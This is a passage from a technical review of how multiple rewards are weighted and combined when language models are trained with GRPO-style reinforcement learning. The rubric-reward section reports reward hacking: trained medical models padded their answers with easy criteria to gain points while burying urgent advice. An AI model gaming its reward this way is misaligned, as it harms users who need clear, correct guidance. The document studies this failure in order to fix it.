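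*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains a model to recommend items and rewards it by the share of human respondents who named the same item. If one response matches a single person out of 40 and the others match nobody, GRPO gives that response the same advantage as if all 40 had named its item. One training run diverged after about 850 steps, but another remained stable once the researchers controlled the length of the lists. Dividing by a standard deviation for the whole batch also avoided the problem.

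Standardising each component separately can also amplify noise. Suppose A's utilities have a standard deviation of 0.12, while C is equally happy with every plan and C's scores vary only through judge errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing by these standard deviations makes C's effective weight twelve times A's, so C's noise has as much influence as A's preferences.

Rescaling helps in the opposite case, when the component with the largest spread is the noisiest. Ichihara and colleagues tested this with a choice between 50 actions and three rewards that reflected the same underlying values, but with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO mostly followed the noisiest reward and learned slowly, while MO-GRPO improved on all three. A developer therefore needs to know what causes the spread before deciding whether to divide by it.

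*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rescales each criterion's scores so that the worst response in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1. If no response exceeds a threshold for acceptable performance, however, the best gets only 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, scores of 0.10 and 0.20 become 0 and 0.5. This lower maximum keeps a poor response from looking like a success, but small scoring errors can still decide which poor response ranks highest.

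### Why equalising the criteria made rankings worse

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tested whether rescaling works well when a developer knows exactly how the judge scores each criterion. Fan and colleagues ranked groups of responses by a judge's scores on separate criteria, and for this test they used true labels showing which responses met which criteria.

The researchers call the difference between a criterion's average score when it is met and when it is not met its reward gain, Δₖ. A judge's score for response i on criterion k is then

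Dᵢₖ = aₖ + ΔₖYᵢₖ + εᵢₖ,

where aₖ is the average score when the criterion is not met, Yᵢₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and εᵢₖ is the remaining error. Gains vary widely. For one judge, Mistral-7B, they averaged 22 points with a standard deviation of about 9. Equally weighted criteria therefore have unequal effects on the total.

If response i meets more criteria than response j, the difference between their rewards is exactly

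Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E.

B is what the score difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the difference in errors. Suppose three criteria have gains of 1, 1 and 4, and response i meets the first two while response j meets only the third. Then B is 0.67 and G is −1.33, so without errors j scores 0.67 higher than i even though it meets fewer criteria.

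Unequal gains can also help when the better response meets the criteria with high gains. Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0 per cent of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.4 per cent when it was negative.

Fan and colleagues then used the true labels to subtract aₖ from each score and divide by Δₖ, which sets every gain to 1 and removes G completely. They measured the share of groups that the judge's scores ranked entirely correctly. The table also includes clipping, their own remedy.

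| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Gains equalised | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3% | 70.3% | 77.2% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 12.4% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 22.0% | 42.1% |

Equalising the gains lowered accuracy in all four cases because dividing the scores by Δₖ also divides their errors. Where the judge barely distinguishes responses that meet a criterion from those that don't, Δₖ is small and the division makes the errors large. In the raw scores, such a criterion has little influence, which is appropriate when the judge can't assess it well.

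MO-GRPO instead divides by the total spread and needs no labels. But it has the same weakness, because it gives a criterion whose scores are pure noise the same spread as one the judge assesses reliably.

### Official and learned weights

The effective coefficient of a criterion with weight wₖ is wₖΔₖ, so weights that express importance may not have the intended effect. The PointRubric benchmark's official weights are 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. Fan and colleagues tested these weights with two judges and five score transformations. Compared with equal weights, the official ones lowered the share of perfectly ranked groups in four of the ten combinations and left it unchanged in two, even though the correct ranking was calculated with the official weights.

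The researchers also trained a small network of 609 parameters to choose the weights, using groups with known rankings. The network takes the judge's scores for all the responses to a prompt, along with each criterion's type, and outputs one set of weights for all of them. The learned weights did better than equal weights in nine of the ten combinations and 0.19 points worse in the other. Most of the gains were small. With Mistral-7B's raw scores, for example, the share rose from 75.8 to 76.2 per cent.

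Learned weights can compensate for a judge that separates some criteria more clearly than others, but they require labelled rankings. Because the network takes the whole group's scores as input, adding a response can also change the weights for all the others.

### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues' remedy limits the influence of any one score. For each prompt, it pools all the responses' scores on all the criteria and splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimises the total distance between the scores and their cluster's median. The two medians become a floor and a ceiling. The method moves scores outside this range to the nearest limit, leaves the others unchanged, and averages the results.

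With clipping, the most a criterion can add to the difference between two responses is the gap between the floor and the ceiling, divided by the number of criteria. Clipping raised the share of perfectly ranked groups in all four cases in the table. Almost all of the benefit came from the ceiling. Of the 1,964 groups, the full method ranked 1,007 correctly, and a version with only the ceiling ranked 1,004 correctly.

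The improvement was larger in training. The researchers used GRPO to train Mistral-7B on writing tasks, with the larger Qwen model as judge, and repeated each run three times. On a separate writing benchmark, the untrained model scored 43.3 out of 100. Training raised this to 45.8 with raw scores and to 52.2 with clipped scores. Clipping still depends on the group, because another response can move the floor or the ceiling.

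### When the components are people

Rescaling scores for quality criteria is mostly an engineering choice, and a developer can test whether it improves the responses. Rescaling people's utilities also involves a claim about how to compare them, because dividing each traveller's utility by its standard deviation assumes that a typical difference between the sampled plans matters equally to everyone.

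That assumption makes sense if the judge's scales are unreliable. Halving B's utilities changes the winner under a plain sum, but standardising them first cancels the halving. Standardising also removes one incentive to exaggerate, since a traveller gains nothing by reporting every like and dislike as twice as strong.

Standardisation also discards real differences in how much people care. If B's utilities range from 0.2 to 0.9 because some plans would ruin the trip, and A's range from 0.60 to 0.62 because A is easygoing, standardisation gives them equal influence. You can't tell from the scores alone whether A has mild preferences or the judge has used a narrow scale for A.

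The differences between the methods are especially clear when stakeholders directly conflict. Suppose three plans give A utilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and give B utilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

- GRPO follows B, who has twice as much at stake, and gives the plans advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22.
- Under MO-GRPO and GDPO, the two travellers' standardised scores cancel exactly, so the model gets no signal from the reward about which plan to prefer.
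- CorrGRPO also follows B, but the correlations in its denominator add up to zero. With the small constant in the published code, the advantages are about 100, 0 and −100.

Exact opposition is unlikely in a large group, but a developer who uses CorrGRPO for people with conflicting interests would need to limit the size of the advantages.

Clipping also means something different for stakeholders' utilities than for criterion scores. An extreme criterion score may only show that the judge is very confident, whereas a very high utility is supposed to represent a real benefit. For plans P, Q, S and T, the clipping method sets a floor of 0.40 and a ceiling of 0.675. P's total falls from 2.15 to 1.75, below S's 1.80, because most of what makes P good for B and C no longer counts. A developer who wants such a ceiling for fairness should choose it openly rather than derive it from the sampled plans.

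Rewards can also be rescaled against past rewards instead of the current group. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) does this for users with different preferences, standardising each reward against past rewards for users of the same type. This largely removes the dependence on a third response. But the method applies to responses that each serve one type of user, and a traveller who appears in a single prompt has no past rewards to standardise against.

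For one-off groups, a developer could score two reference plans per traveller, such as staying at home and a trip designed for that person alone, before sampling any candidates. Setting these scores to 0 and 1 gives each traveller a scale that doesn't depend on the sampled candidates, but the developer has to produce the extra plans. This method still assumes that the distance between the two references matters equally to everyone.

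If each person's zero point is meaningful, multiplying the utilities, as the Nash product does, removes the need to choose units and prevents a third response from affecting how two others compare. Li and colleagues compared multiplying quality and diversity with adding their standardised scores. The product won 55.2 per cent of comparisons on their standard test, compared with 53.2 per cent for the sum, and the two methods did about equally well on creative writing.

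## Should the weights change as training proceeds?

Rescaling within a group makes a stakeholder's influence depend on the other sampled responses. A developer can instead base the weights on how well the model has served each stakeholder so far. GRPO then compares all the candidate responses at a given training step using the same weights. The weights change between steps, so the training objective does too.

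Suppose A, B and C are now types of traveller who appear in thousands of training prompts. If A has fared badly and its weight has risen from 0.33 to 0.50, training switches from favouring plan P to favouring plan Q, and P's reward drops although the plan is the same. A developer therefore cannot compare rewards from different training steps, and has to track each type's average utility separately to see whether the model is improving.

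### Training for the worst-off group

Two methods from 2024 shift training towards whichever group the model serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first sorts people into groups with similar preferences and fits a reward model for each group. At every training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy on that group's reward alone. One group's reward model therefore scores every candidate at a given step, whereas under the hard minimum described earlier, A's utility might set the reward of one plan and B's the reward of another.

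The researchers tested the method on groups of users simulated by GPT-4. For one pair of groups, a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons predicted the second group's choices 70 per cent of the time when the groups were equal in size. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42 per cent. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. The MaxMin model won 57.5 per cent of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 60.0 per cent judged by the second's. Models trained on the single reward won 56.0 and 52.0 per cent when the groups were equal, and 55.1 and 45.1 per cent when the first group was ten times as large. The MaxMin model learned from equal groups, so it is fairer to compare it with the single-reward model that did too. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points are uninformative.

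Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, change the weights gradually. Their method shares the abbreviation GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization but works differently. It trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a loss that is high when the model fails to favour the response a group preferred. Each step has three parts:

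1. The algorithm draws a preference pair from one group.
2. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets the speed of the change and the loss includes a correction for the group's size. It then rescales all the weights to add up to one.
3. It updates the model on the pair, in proportion to the group's new weight.

Because the multiplications accumulate, a group's weight reflects its total loss since training began. On survey answers from five countries, the method moved weight to the two countries where Gemma 2B performed worst. Compared with unweighted training, it lowered the highest loss and narrowed the gap between countries. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit when groups are similar in size and difficulty. They also warn that concentrating on the worst-off group may lower average performance, and they suggest an adjustable compromise between helping that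 group and maintaining the average.

The prompts in this method name the group, so the model can give each country its own answer, but three travellers who share one itinerary must all get the same answer.

### Why the last policy may not be the best one

Training to maximize the worst-off group's utility alternates between two updates. The policy update raises the weighted sum of utilities, and the weight update lowers it by moving weight to groups with lower utility.

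Take the two people from the earlier example, whose only possible responses have utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let p be the probability of the first response and w the first person's weight. The expected weighted sum is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

In a plain gradient method, p rises in proportion to 2w − 1 and w falls in proportion to 2p − 1. The fair balance is at p = w = 0.5. Suppose training starts with p at 0.8 and w at 0.5. The first person is better off, so w falls, and p follows. By the time p reaches 0.5, w has dropped to about 0.2, so p keeps falling until it reaches 0.2. The process then reverses. If both updates use the same small step size, p swings between 0.2 and 0.8 indefinitely. Its average over time is a fair 0.5, but the policy at any moment may leave one person with an expected utility of 0.2.

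The guarantee that Ramesh and colleagues prove has the same limitation. It covers the average of the model's parameter settings over T steps, but developers usually deploy the final model. The average's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The guarantee also requires a convex loss, which they obtain by training only the model's last layer.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the same problem in training with safety constraints, where adjustable multipliers on the constraints act as weights. It damps the swings with an optimistic update, which extrapolates from recent steps. The paper proves that the final policy converges if the optimiser can choose any probability distribution over responses. Training a real network is harder because the problem is no longer convex in the network's parameters.

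In the two-person example, the swings occur because the weights depend on the policies from many earlier steps. MaxMin-RLHF bases its weights only on the current policy, so it would keep p within about one step of 0.5, although it would repeatedly switch between the two people's rewards.

### How APPA updates its weights

APPA, the method of Srewa and colleagues, uses a fading memory instead. The stakeholders are survey groups, such as the people of a country, and each group scores the model's answers from 0 to 1. One training step works as follows:

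1. The model answers a batch of questions, and every group scores every answer.
2. The algorithm computes each group's weight from its running average hᵍ before this batch, using a reversed softmax: αᵍ = exp[(1 − hᵍ)/0.1], divided by the sum of the same expression over all groups.
3. It combines the N groups' scores for each answer as R = log[(exp(α₁r₁) + … + exp(α_N r_N)) / N].
4. If the groups' scores are nearly equal across the batch, it uses their plain average instead.
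5. It updates the policy on these rewards with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO that trains a second model to predict rewards.
6. It updates each running average to 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times the group's average score in this batch.

A group whose running average is 0.1 below another's gets 2.7 times the weight. For each question, the test in step 4 divides the standard deviation of the groups' scores by their mean to get c. It then averages 1/(1 + c²) over the questions. The algorithm switches to the plain average when the result reaches 0.99, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation of about 10 per cent of the mean.

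In the two-person example, the swings die out if the weights are based on a fading average and the policy moves in small steps, because old results lose their influence before they can push the policy far past the balance.

The formula in step 3 resembles the soft minimum, but its exponents are positive instead of negative. It is therefore convex in the rewards, and spreading the groups' scores apart can raise the result. If two groups have equal histories, a response that scores 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other gets a reward of 0.270, while one that scores 0.5 for both gets 0.250. This bias toward unequal scores is mild, and it weakens as the number of groups grows, because each exponent gets smaller.

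APPA therefore favors lagging groups only through its weights, so a group that has usually fared well gets no special protection from a response that is terrible for it. Srewa and colleagues note that a lagging group doesn't always have the most influence on an update, because a group's effective weight grows with its score for the current answer. Within a step, the reward is still monotone and continuous, because the weights are positive and the same for every answer.

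### Where APPA wins and where it doesn't

The researchers trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to predict the survey answers of either countries or US demographic groups. Each model gives one prediction for all the groups, and its reward from each group depends on how closely the prediction matches that group's answers. A separate model supplies the groups' answers, because the surveys have gaps. In the ranking task, the model orders the possible answers by popularity. The table gives the average score across groups, followed by the worst group's score.

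| Model and groups | Averaging | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, countries | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama, countries | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen, countries | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Gemma, US groups | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Llama, US groups | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
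| Qwen, US groups | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The paper's reported gain of up to 28 per cent for the worst group comes from the first row, where APPA scored 0.461 and averaging scored 0.359. The original Gemma model scored 0.434, but fine-tuning on the majority's answers cut this to 0.329 before reinforcement learning began. APPA therefore ended only 6 per cent above the original model.

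With US groups, taking the minimum worked better than APPA for the worst group in two of the three models, and averaging gave Gemma a higher average score than APPA did. In the other task, where models had to give the share of people choosing each answer, APPA did best in most cases. The exception was the small Qwen model with US groups, where taking the minimum gave a higher average score than APPA (0.823 against 0.780).

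The comparison includes only the mean and the hard minimum. A soft minimum with fixed settings might have done as well without any memory, and it would have protected the worst-off group on each answer.

### Adaptive weights for quality criteria

Other methods change the weights between criteria for judging a response, and none of the following experiments combined people's utilities. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods and tests them mainly on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward combines accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

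The first method keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2. This multiplier depends on hypervolume, the size of the region of score combinations that at least one saved version of the model matches or beats. If the latest version enlarges that region, the next step's rewards get a higher multiplier. With REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, and weights that emphasised accuracy, all three measures improved, and accuracy rose from 78.9 to 80.5 per cent. But with equal weights, accuracy fell from 79.8 to 78.8 per cent.

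Standard GRPO cancels such a multiplier when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Yet the reported accuracy rose from 83.2 to 85.0 per cent under GRPO with accuracy-focused weights. Unless the implementation skips that division, this difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

The second method changes the weights during training. It computes each component's gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise that component fastest. The component's influence Iᵢ is the inner product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients. The method multiplies the component's weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ) and then rescales the weights, where η and μ control how fast the weights change. A component gains weight when improving it also improves the others, or when its gradient is large. The next table compares this method with equal fixed weights, averaging over the best versions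 of the model from each setup. RLOO is another algorithm related to GRPO.

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Equal | 76.0% | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Gradient-based | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Equal | 82.0% | 847 | 0.937 |
| RLOO | Gradient-based | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |

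The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, yet responses still became shorter. Lu and colleagues explain that the model learns brevity quickly, so further effort is better directed at accuracy. The method reached its best versions about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70. With two other models, shortening responses always reduced accuracy, and adapting the weights gave little benefit.

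*SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) increases the weight of criteria that are reliably improving. For each of eight criteria, it tracks a running mean and standard deviation, and subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation from the mean. It then multiplies the criterion's weight by exp(3Q), where Q is the change in this figure since the last step, and rescales. It also gives more weight to the types of prompt on which responses differ most in the criteria that currently matter.

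SPARD averaged 50.03 over seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 48.46 for equal fixed weights. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 63.69 and 62.17. Part of the gain comes from the weighting of prompts. When the researchers switched off only the adaptive criterion weights, Qwen2.5-7B's creative writing score fell from 52.49 to 51.24 and its coding score stayed the same. The same change raised Qwen3-8B's score on science questions from 49.49 to 51.01.

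These rules would have troubling effects if applied to people instead of criteria. SPARD would reduce the weight of a group whose utility has stalled or fallen, which is the opposite of what APPA does. The gradient-based rule would favour stakeholders who agree with the majority. Suppose B and C want the model to change in one direction and A wants the opposite, with gradients of 1, 1 and −1. The gradients add up to 1, so B and C each have an influence of 1 and A has −1. With η/μ at 0.1 and unchanged gradients, ten updates would cut A's weight from 0.33 to 0.06. Concentrating on what the model can learn is sensible when weighting criteria, but here it would take away most of the dissenter's say.

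### Trade-offs that fixed weights miss

Lu and colleagues also argue that weights should change because fixed ones cannot reach every efficient trade-off. In the earlier example with utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), no weights give the compromise the highest score, even though no other response is better for both people.

On a graph with one person's utility on each axis, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The response with the highest reward is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards. The compromise lies in a dent between the other two responses, so the line always passes it before reaching at least one of them. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it well known that linear weights cannot find solutions off the convex hull, the outer boundary that bridges such dents.

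A policy that chooses (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, which is more than the compromise gives them, so averaging fills the dent. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that the average utilities achievable by stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities can therefore find, with suitable weights, every policy that no other policy beats for everyone.

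But training may not settle on a policy even if it can find it. With equal weights, (1, 0), (0, 1) and every mixture of them have the same expected reward of 0.5, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the even mixture. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that for any linear weights, some deterministic policy is optimal. A penalty for moving away from the reference model can break the tie, but it favours the reference model's own mixture. The even mixture is also a lottery for a single shared trip, so if people prefer a certain 0.45 each, they need a nonlinear rule for scoring each response.

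Changing the weights during training doesn't make GRPO favor the compromise either. If GRPO samples these three responses together, their mean reward is 0.483 for any weights, while the compromise always gets 0.45, so its advantage is negative at every step. The gains that Lu and colleagues report therefore more plausibly come from better use of a limited number of training steps than from trade-offs that linear weights cannot reach.

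### Instability when the reward keeps changing

The most dramatic evidence of harm comes from small cooperative games, not from language model training. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated agents with a bonus reward made of five weighted features. A language model set the weights from written instructions. In a game where three agents must cover three landmarks, the success rates over five runs were:

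| Weights for the bonus reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 74.4% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% |
| Weights frozen within long phases | 84.1% |
| Smoothed weights (a fifth of the way to the new values each episode) | 86.7% |

The bonus was only about 5 per cent as large as the main reward, too small to simply overwhelm it. The researchers attribute the collapse mostly to the algorithm relearning from up to 5,000 stored episodes, whose rewards came from outdated weights. The damage depended on the task and the algorithm. In a second game, adding the bonus raised the success rate from 0.1 to 95.0 per cent, even with constantly changing weights. With a simpler learning algorithm, the success rate in the landmark game fell only from 80.0 to 75.2 per cent.

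GRPO mostly learns from fresh responses, which the developer scores with the current weights, so stale rewards are a much smaller risk. Unlike the PPO used in APPA, it has no second model that must relearn how much reward to expect when the weights change. The changing objective is still a problem for all of these methods, because one training step can undo what an earlier step reinforced.

Smoothing is the most common remedy, but it needs tuning. In the landmark game, the final success rate was 42 per cent when the weights moved a tenth of the way to their new values each episode, 86 per cent when they moved a fifth, and 57.5 per cent when they moved three tenths. These were single runs, so the erratic pattern may partly reflect chance. Slow updates also help. SPARD changes its weights only at intervals and penalises large changes, while Lu and colleagues shrink the weight updates over time,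 which keeps the ratio between any two weights within a fixed limit. APPA also limits changes by stopping its adjustments once groups are nearly equal, but its threshold introduces a change of its own because batches just below it use a different formula from those just above it.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts each update but keeps the final objective fixed. The method trains on preference pairs for separate quality criteria. It starts from the gradients weighted as the user specified and adds a correction towards the criteria that would otherwise improve least. The correction can overshoot towards a criterion the user cares little about, so the method caps each criterion's share of it at the user's weight. If the user gave brevity a weight of 0.2 and the correction would give it 0.9, the method uses 0.2. Chen and colleagues prove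 that, under standard smoothness assumptions, training still approaches a point where no small change would improve the original weighted objective. The method therefore suits a developer who has already decided how much each stakeholder should count.

### Groups with a history

Weights based on past results, like rescaling against past rewards, require the same stakeholders to appear repeatedly. If each traveller appears only once, a developer would have to track categories of travellers, such as people with limited mobility, and the weights would protect each category only on average.

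The method also assumes that score levels are comparable across groups. Subtracting 0.1 from all of one group's scores is harmless under fixed weights, but under APPA it multiplies that group's weight relative to the others by 2.7. A group could therefore gain influence by underreporting its satisfaction, and a judge that scores one group more strictly would increase that group's influence even if no one intended it.

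Some groups are also harder to please. If one group has reached its best achievable average of 0.5 and the others already have 0.9, APPA's formula gives the first group about 55 times the weight of any other, although further training can't help it. Measuring each group's score against that of a model trained for that group alone would show how much the score could still improve, but this requires an extra training run per group.

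## Is an explicit formula better than a judge's overall score?

In the travel experiments, a model trained on separate scores for each traveller, combined with fixed weights, did better than one trained on a judge's overall score. But in several experiments with quality criteria, models trained on a judge's overall score did better than models trained on a weighted sum of the same criteria. Except where this section mentions travellers, the reward components are criteria for an answer to one user rather than scores for different people.

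### A judge with a list of criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, made the comparison on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model that had seen a reference answer wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for that question alone. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per question, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They turned the rubric into a reward in two ways:

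- For the weighted sum, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. A formula adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.8 for avoiding a pitfall) and divides by the total weight.
- For holistic scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one score from 1 to 10.

They tested the medical models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

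| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score without a rubric | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Holistic score, rubrics by o3-mini | 0.311 | 0.386 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| Holistic score, rubrics by GPT-4o | 0.319 | 0.366 |

Holistic scoring beat the weighted sum in all four comparisons. The HealthBench result is surprising because HealthBench itself adds up weighted criteria. Some of the gaps are small, though, and the four runs behind each GPQA figure repeat only the test, without retraining the model. Training on a judge's overall score without a rubric raised the HealthBench result from the untrained model's 0.082 to 0.249. Giving the judge a rubric raised it further, to 0.311 or 0.319, and having the judge compare each response with a reference answer instead raised it to 0.316.

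Gunjal and colleagues think the judge does better because it can balance the criteria differently for each question. In a further test of holistic scoring, however, leaving the weights out of the rubrics raised the HealthBench score only from 0.372 to 0.376, so the judge evidently made little use of them.

The weights are another possible explanation. The instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose omission makes the response invalid. But in the weighted sum, an important criterion (0.7) and an optional one (0.3) together add as much as an essential one (1.0). A response can therefore miss something essential and make up the lost reward by meeting other criteria.

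### How easy criteria pay for a missed one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports what happens when training exploits this kind of compensation. The researchers used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on medical questions, with a weighted sum of roughly 30 criteria per question as the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged the answers on two measures. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each question, the kind of score the training raises. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that the training never used. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, such as by clearly telling someone to seek emergency care.

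Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. For a model with 8 billion parameters, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", that model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the message, one of which is not to bury an emergency referral in wordy text.

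A weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, regardless of how hard it is to meet. One rubric in the training data, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, stating that the pain followed the accident earns 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury earns 7. An answer that omits the warning signs but repeats what the user said and mentions whiplash can therefore score 5 points more than one that only lists the warning signs. A small model can't reliably do the clinical reasoning that good triage requires, but it can easily make the other two statements.

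The researchers also measured this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

Several controls make other explanations less likely. Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42 per cent but left appropriateness at 27.1. Scores from GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, were lower throughout but showed the same fall, from 33.7 to 14.4. Fine-tuning on the dataset's example answers, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the data alone do not explain the fall. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

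Better weights didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests, but appropriateness still ended at 25.3.

### Changing the rule but not the criteria

Two other rules used every criterion word for word. The first sorts the criteria into two to five groups and adds a group's weight to the score only if the judge finds that all its criteria hold. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The second, holistic scoring, recovered 38 per cent.

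The researchers' own method, ProRubric, also uses groups, but a language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends in a failure clause. The clause names something that makes the whole group fail, whatever else the answer contains. The car accident rubric becomes four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The first fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The reward is

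R = (W₁s₁ + … + W_K s_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K),

where W_k is the total weight of the criteria in group k, and s_k is 1 if the judge passes the group and 0 otherwise. If the criteria hold independently of one another, making one of them more likely raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds. A stray mention of whiplash earns almost nothing in a group that the answer otherwise fails.

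| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

ProRubric and holistic scoring are practically tied. GPT-5.6-luna rated ProRubric's appropriateness at 20.3, slightly below holistic scoring (21.6) and the groups with the original wording (22.4). ProRubric had a clearer advantage on science questions, where the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points on average, while holistic scoring recovered between 0.5 and 3.2.

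None of these rewards brought the medical model back to its original appropriateness. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to compensation between groups, since the groups' scores are still added together. Their results cast doubt on this explanation. When they merged all the criteria into a single group, there were no other groups to compensate for it, yet appropriateness was still only 36.9 and the answers were almost as long.

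Part of the problem is probably that the criteria are incomplete. The researchers added a criterion to every rubric that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness under the plain weighted sum then rose to 34.2, about as much as it did with grouping. It rose to 43.1 under ProRubric and 44.1 under holistic scoring. The test favors the added criterion, which is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, but the results still show that improving the list of criteria and improving the rule for combining them can each help.

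*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean technology company NAVER, found a similar result with a larger model. It compared the two rewards on a medical model with 31 billion parameters.

| Reward, after 200 steps | HealthBench Hard | Adjusted for length | HealthBench Professional | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| Holistic score | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

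Training with the weighted sum produced higher raw scores than training with holistic scoring, but much lower scores once the benchmark penalised long answers. Answers trained with the weighted sum met 89.6 per cent of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9 per cent under holistic scoring, but grew to about twice the length. The team suggests that a holistic judge stops raising its score once further details no longer change its overall impression, whereas a weighted sum keeps rewarding each one. The team chose holistic scoring for this stage of training.

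### Criteria that depend on one another

A weighted sum can also add or subtract points for one criterion when another criterion it depends on isn't met. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that earns credit for using evidence even though its facts are wrong. Another response might lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer even though it gives no medical advice.

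Their method, GEAR, keeps the separate scores but links the criteria that depend on each other. It fixes the links for each question before the judge sees any response. The adjusted score of criterion i is

qᵢ = pᵢ × the product over its prerequisites j of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼ],

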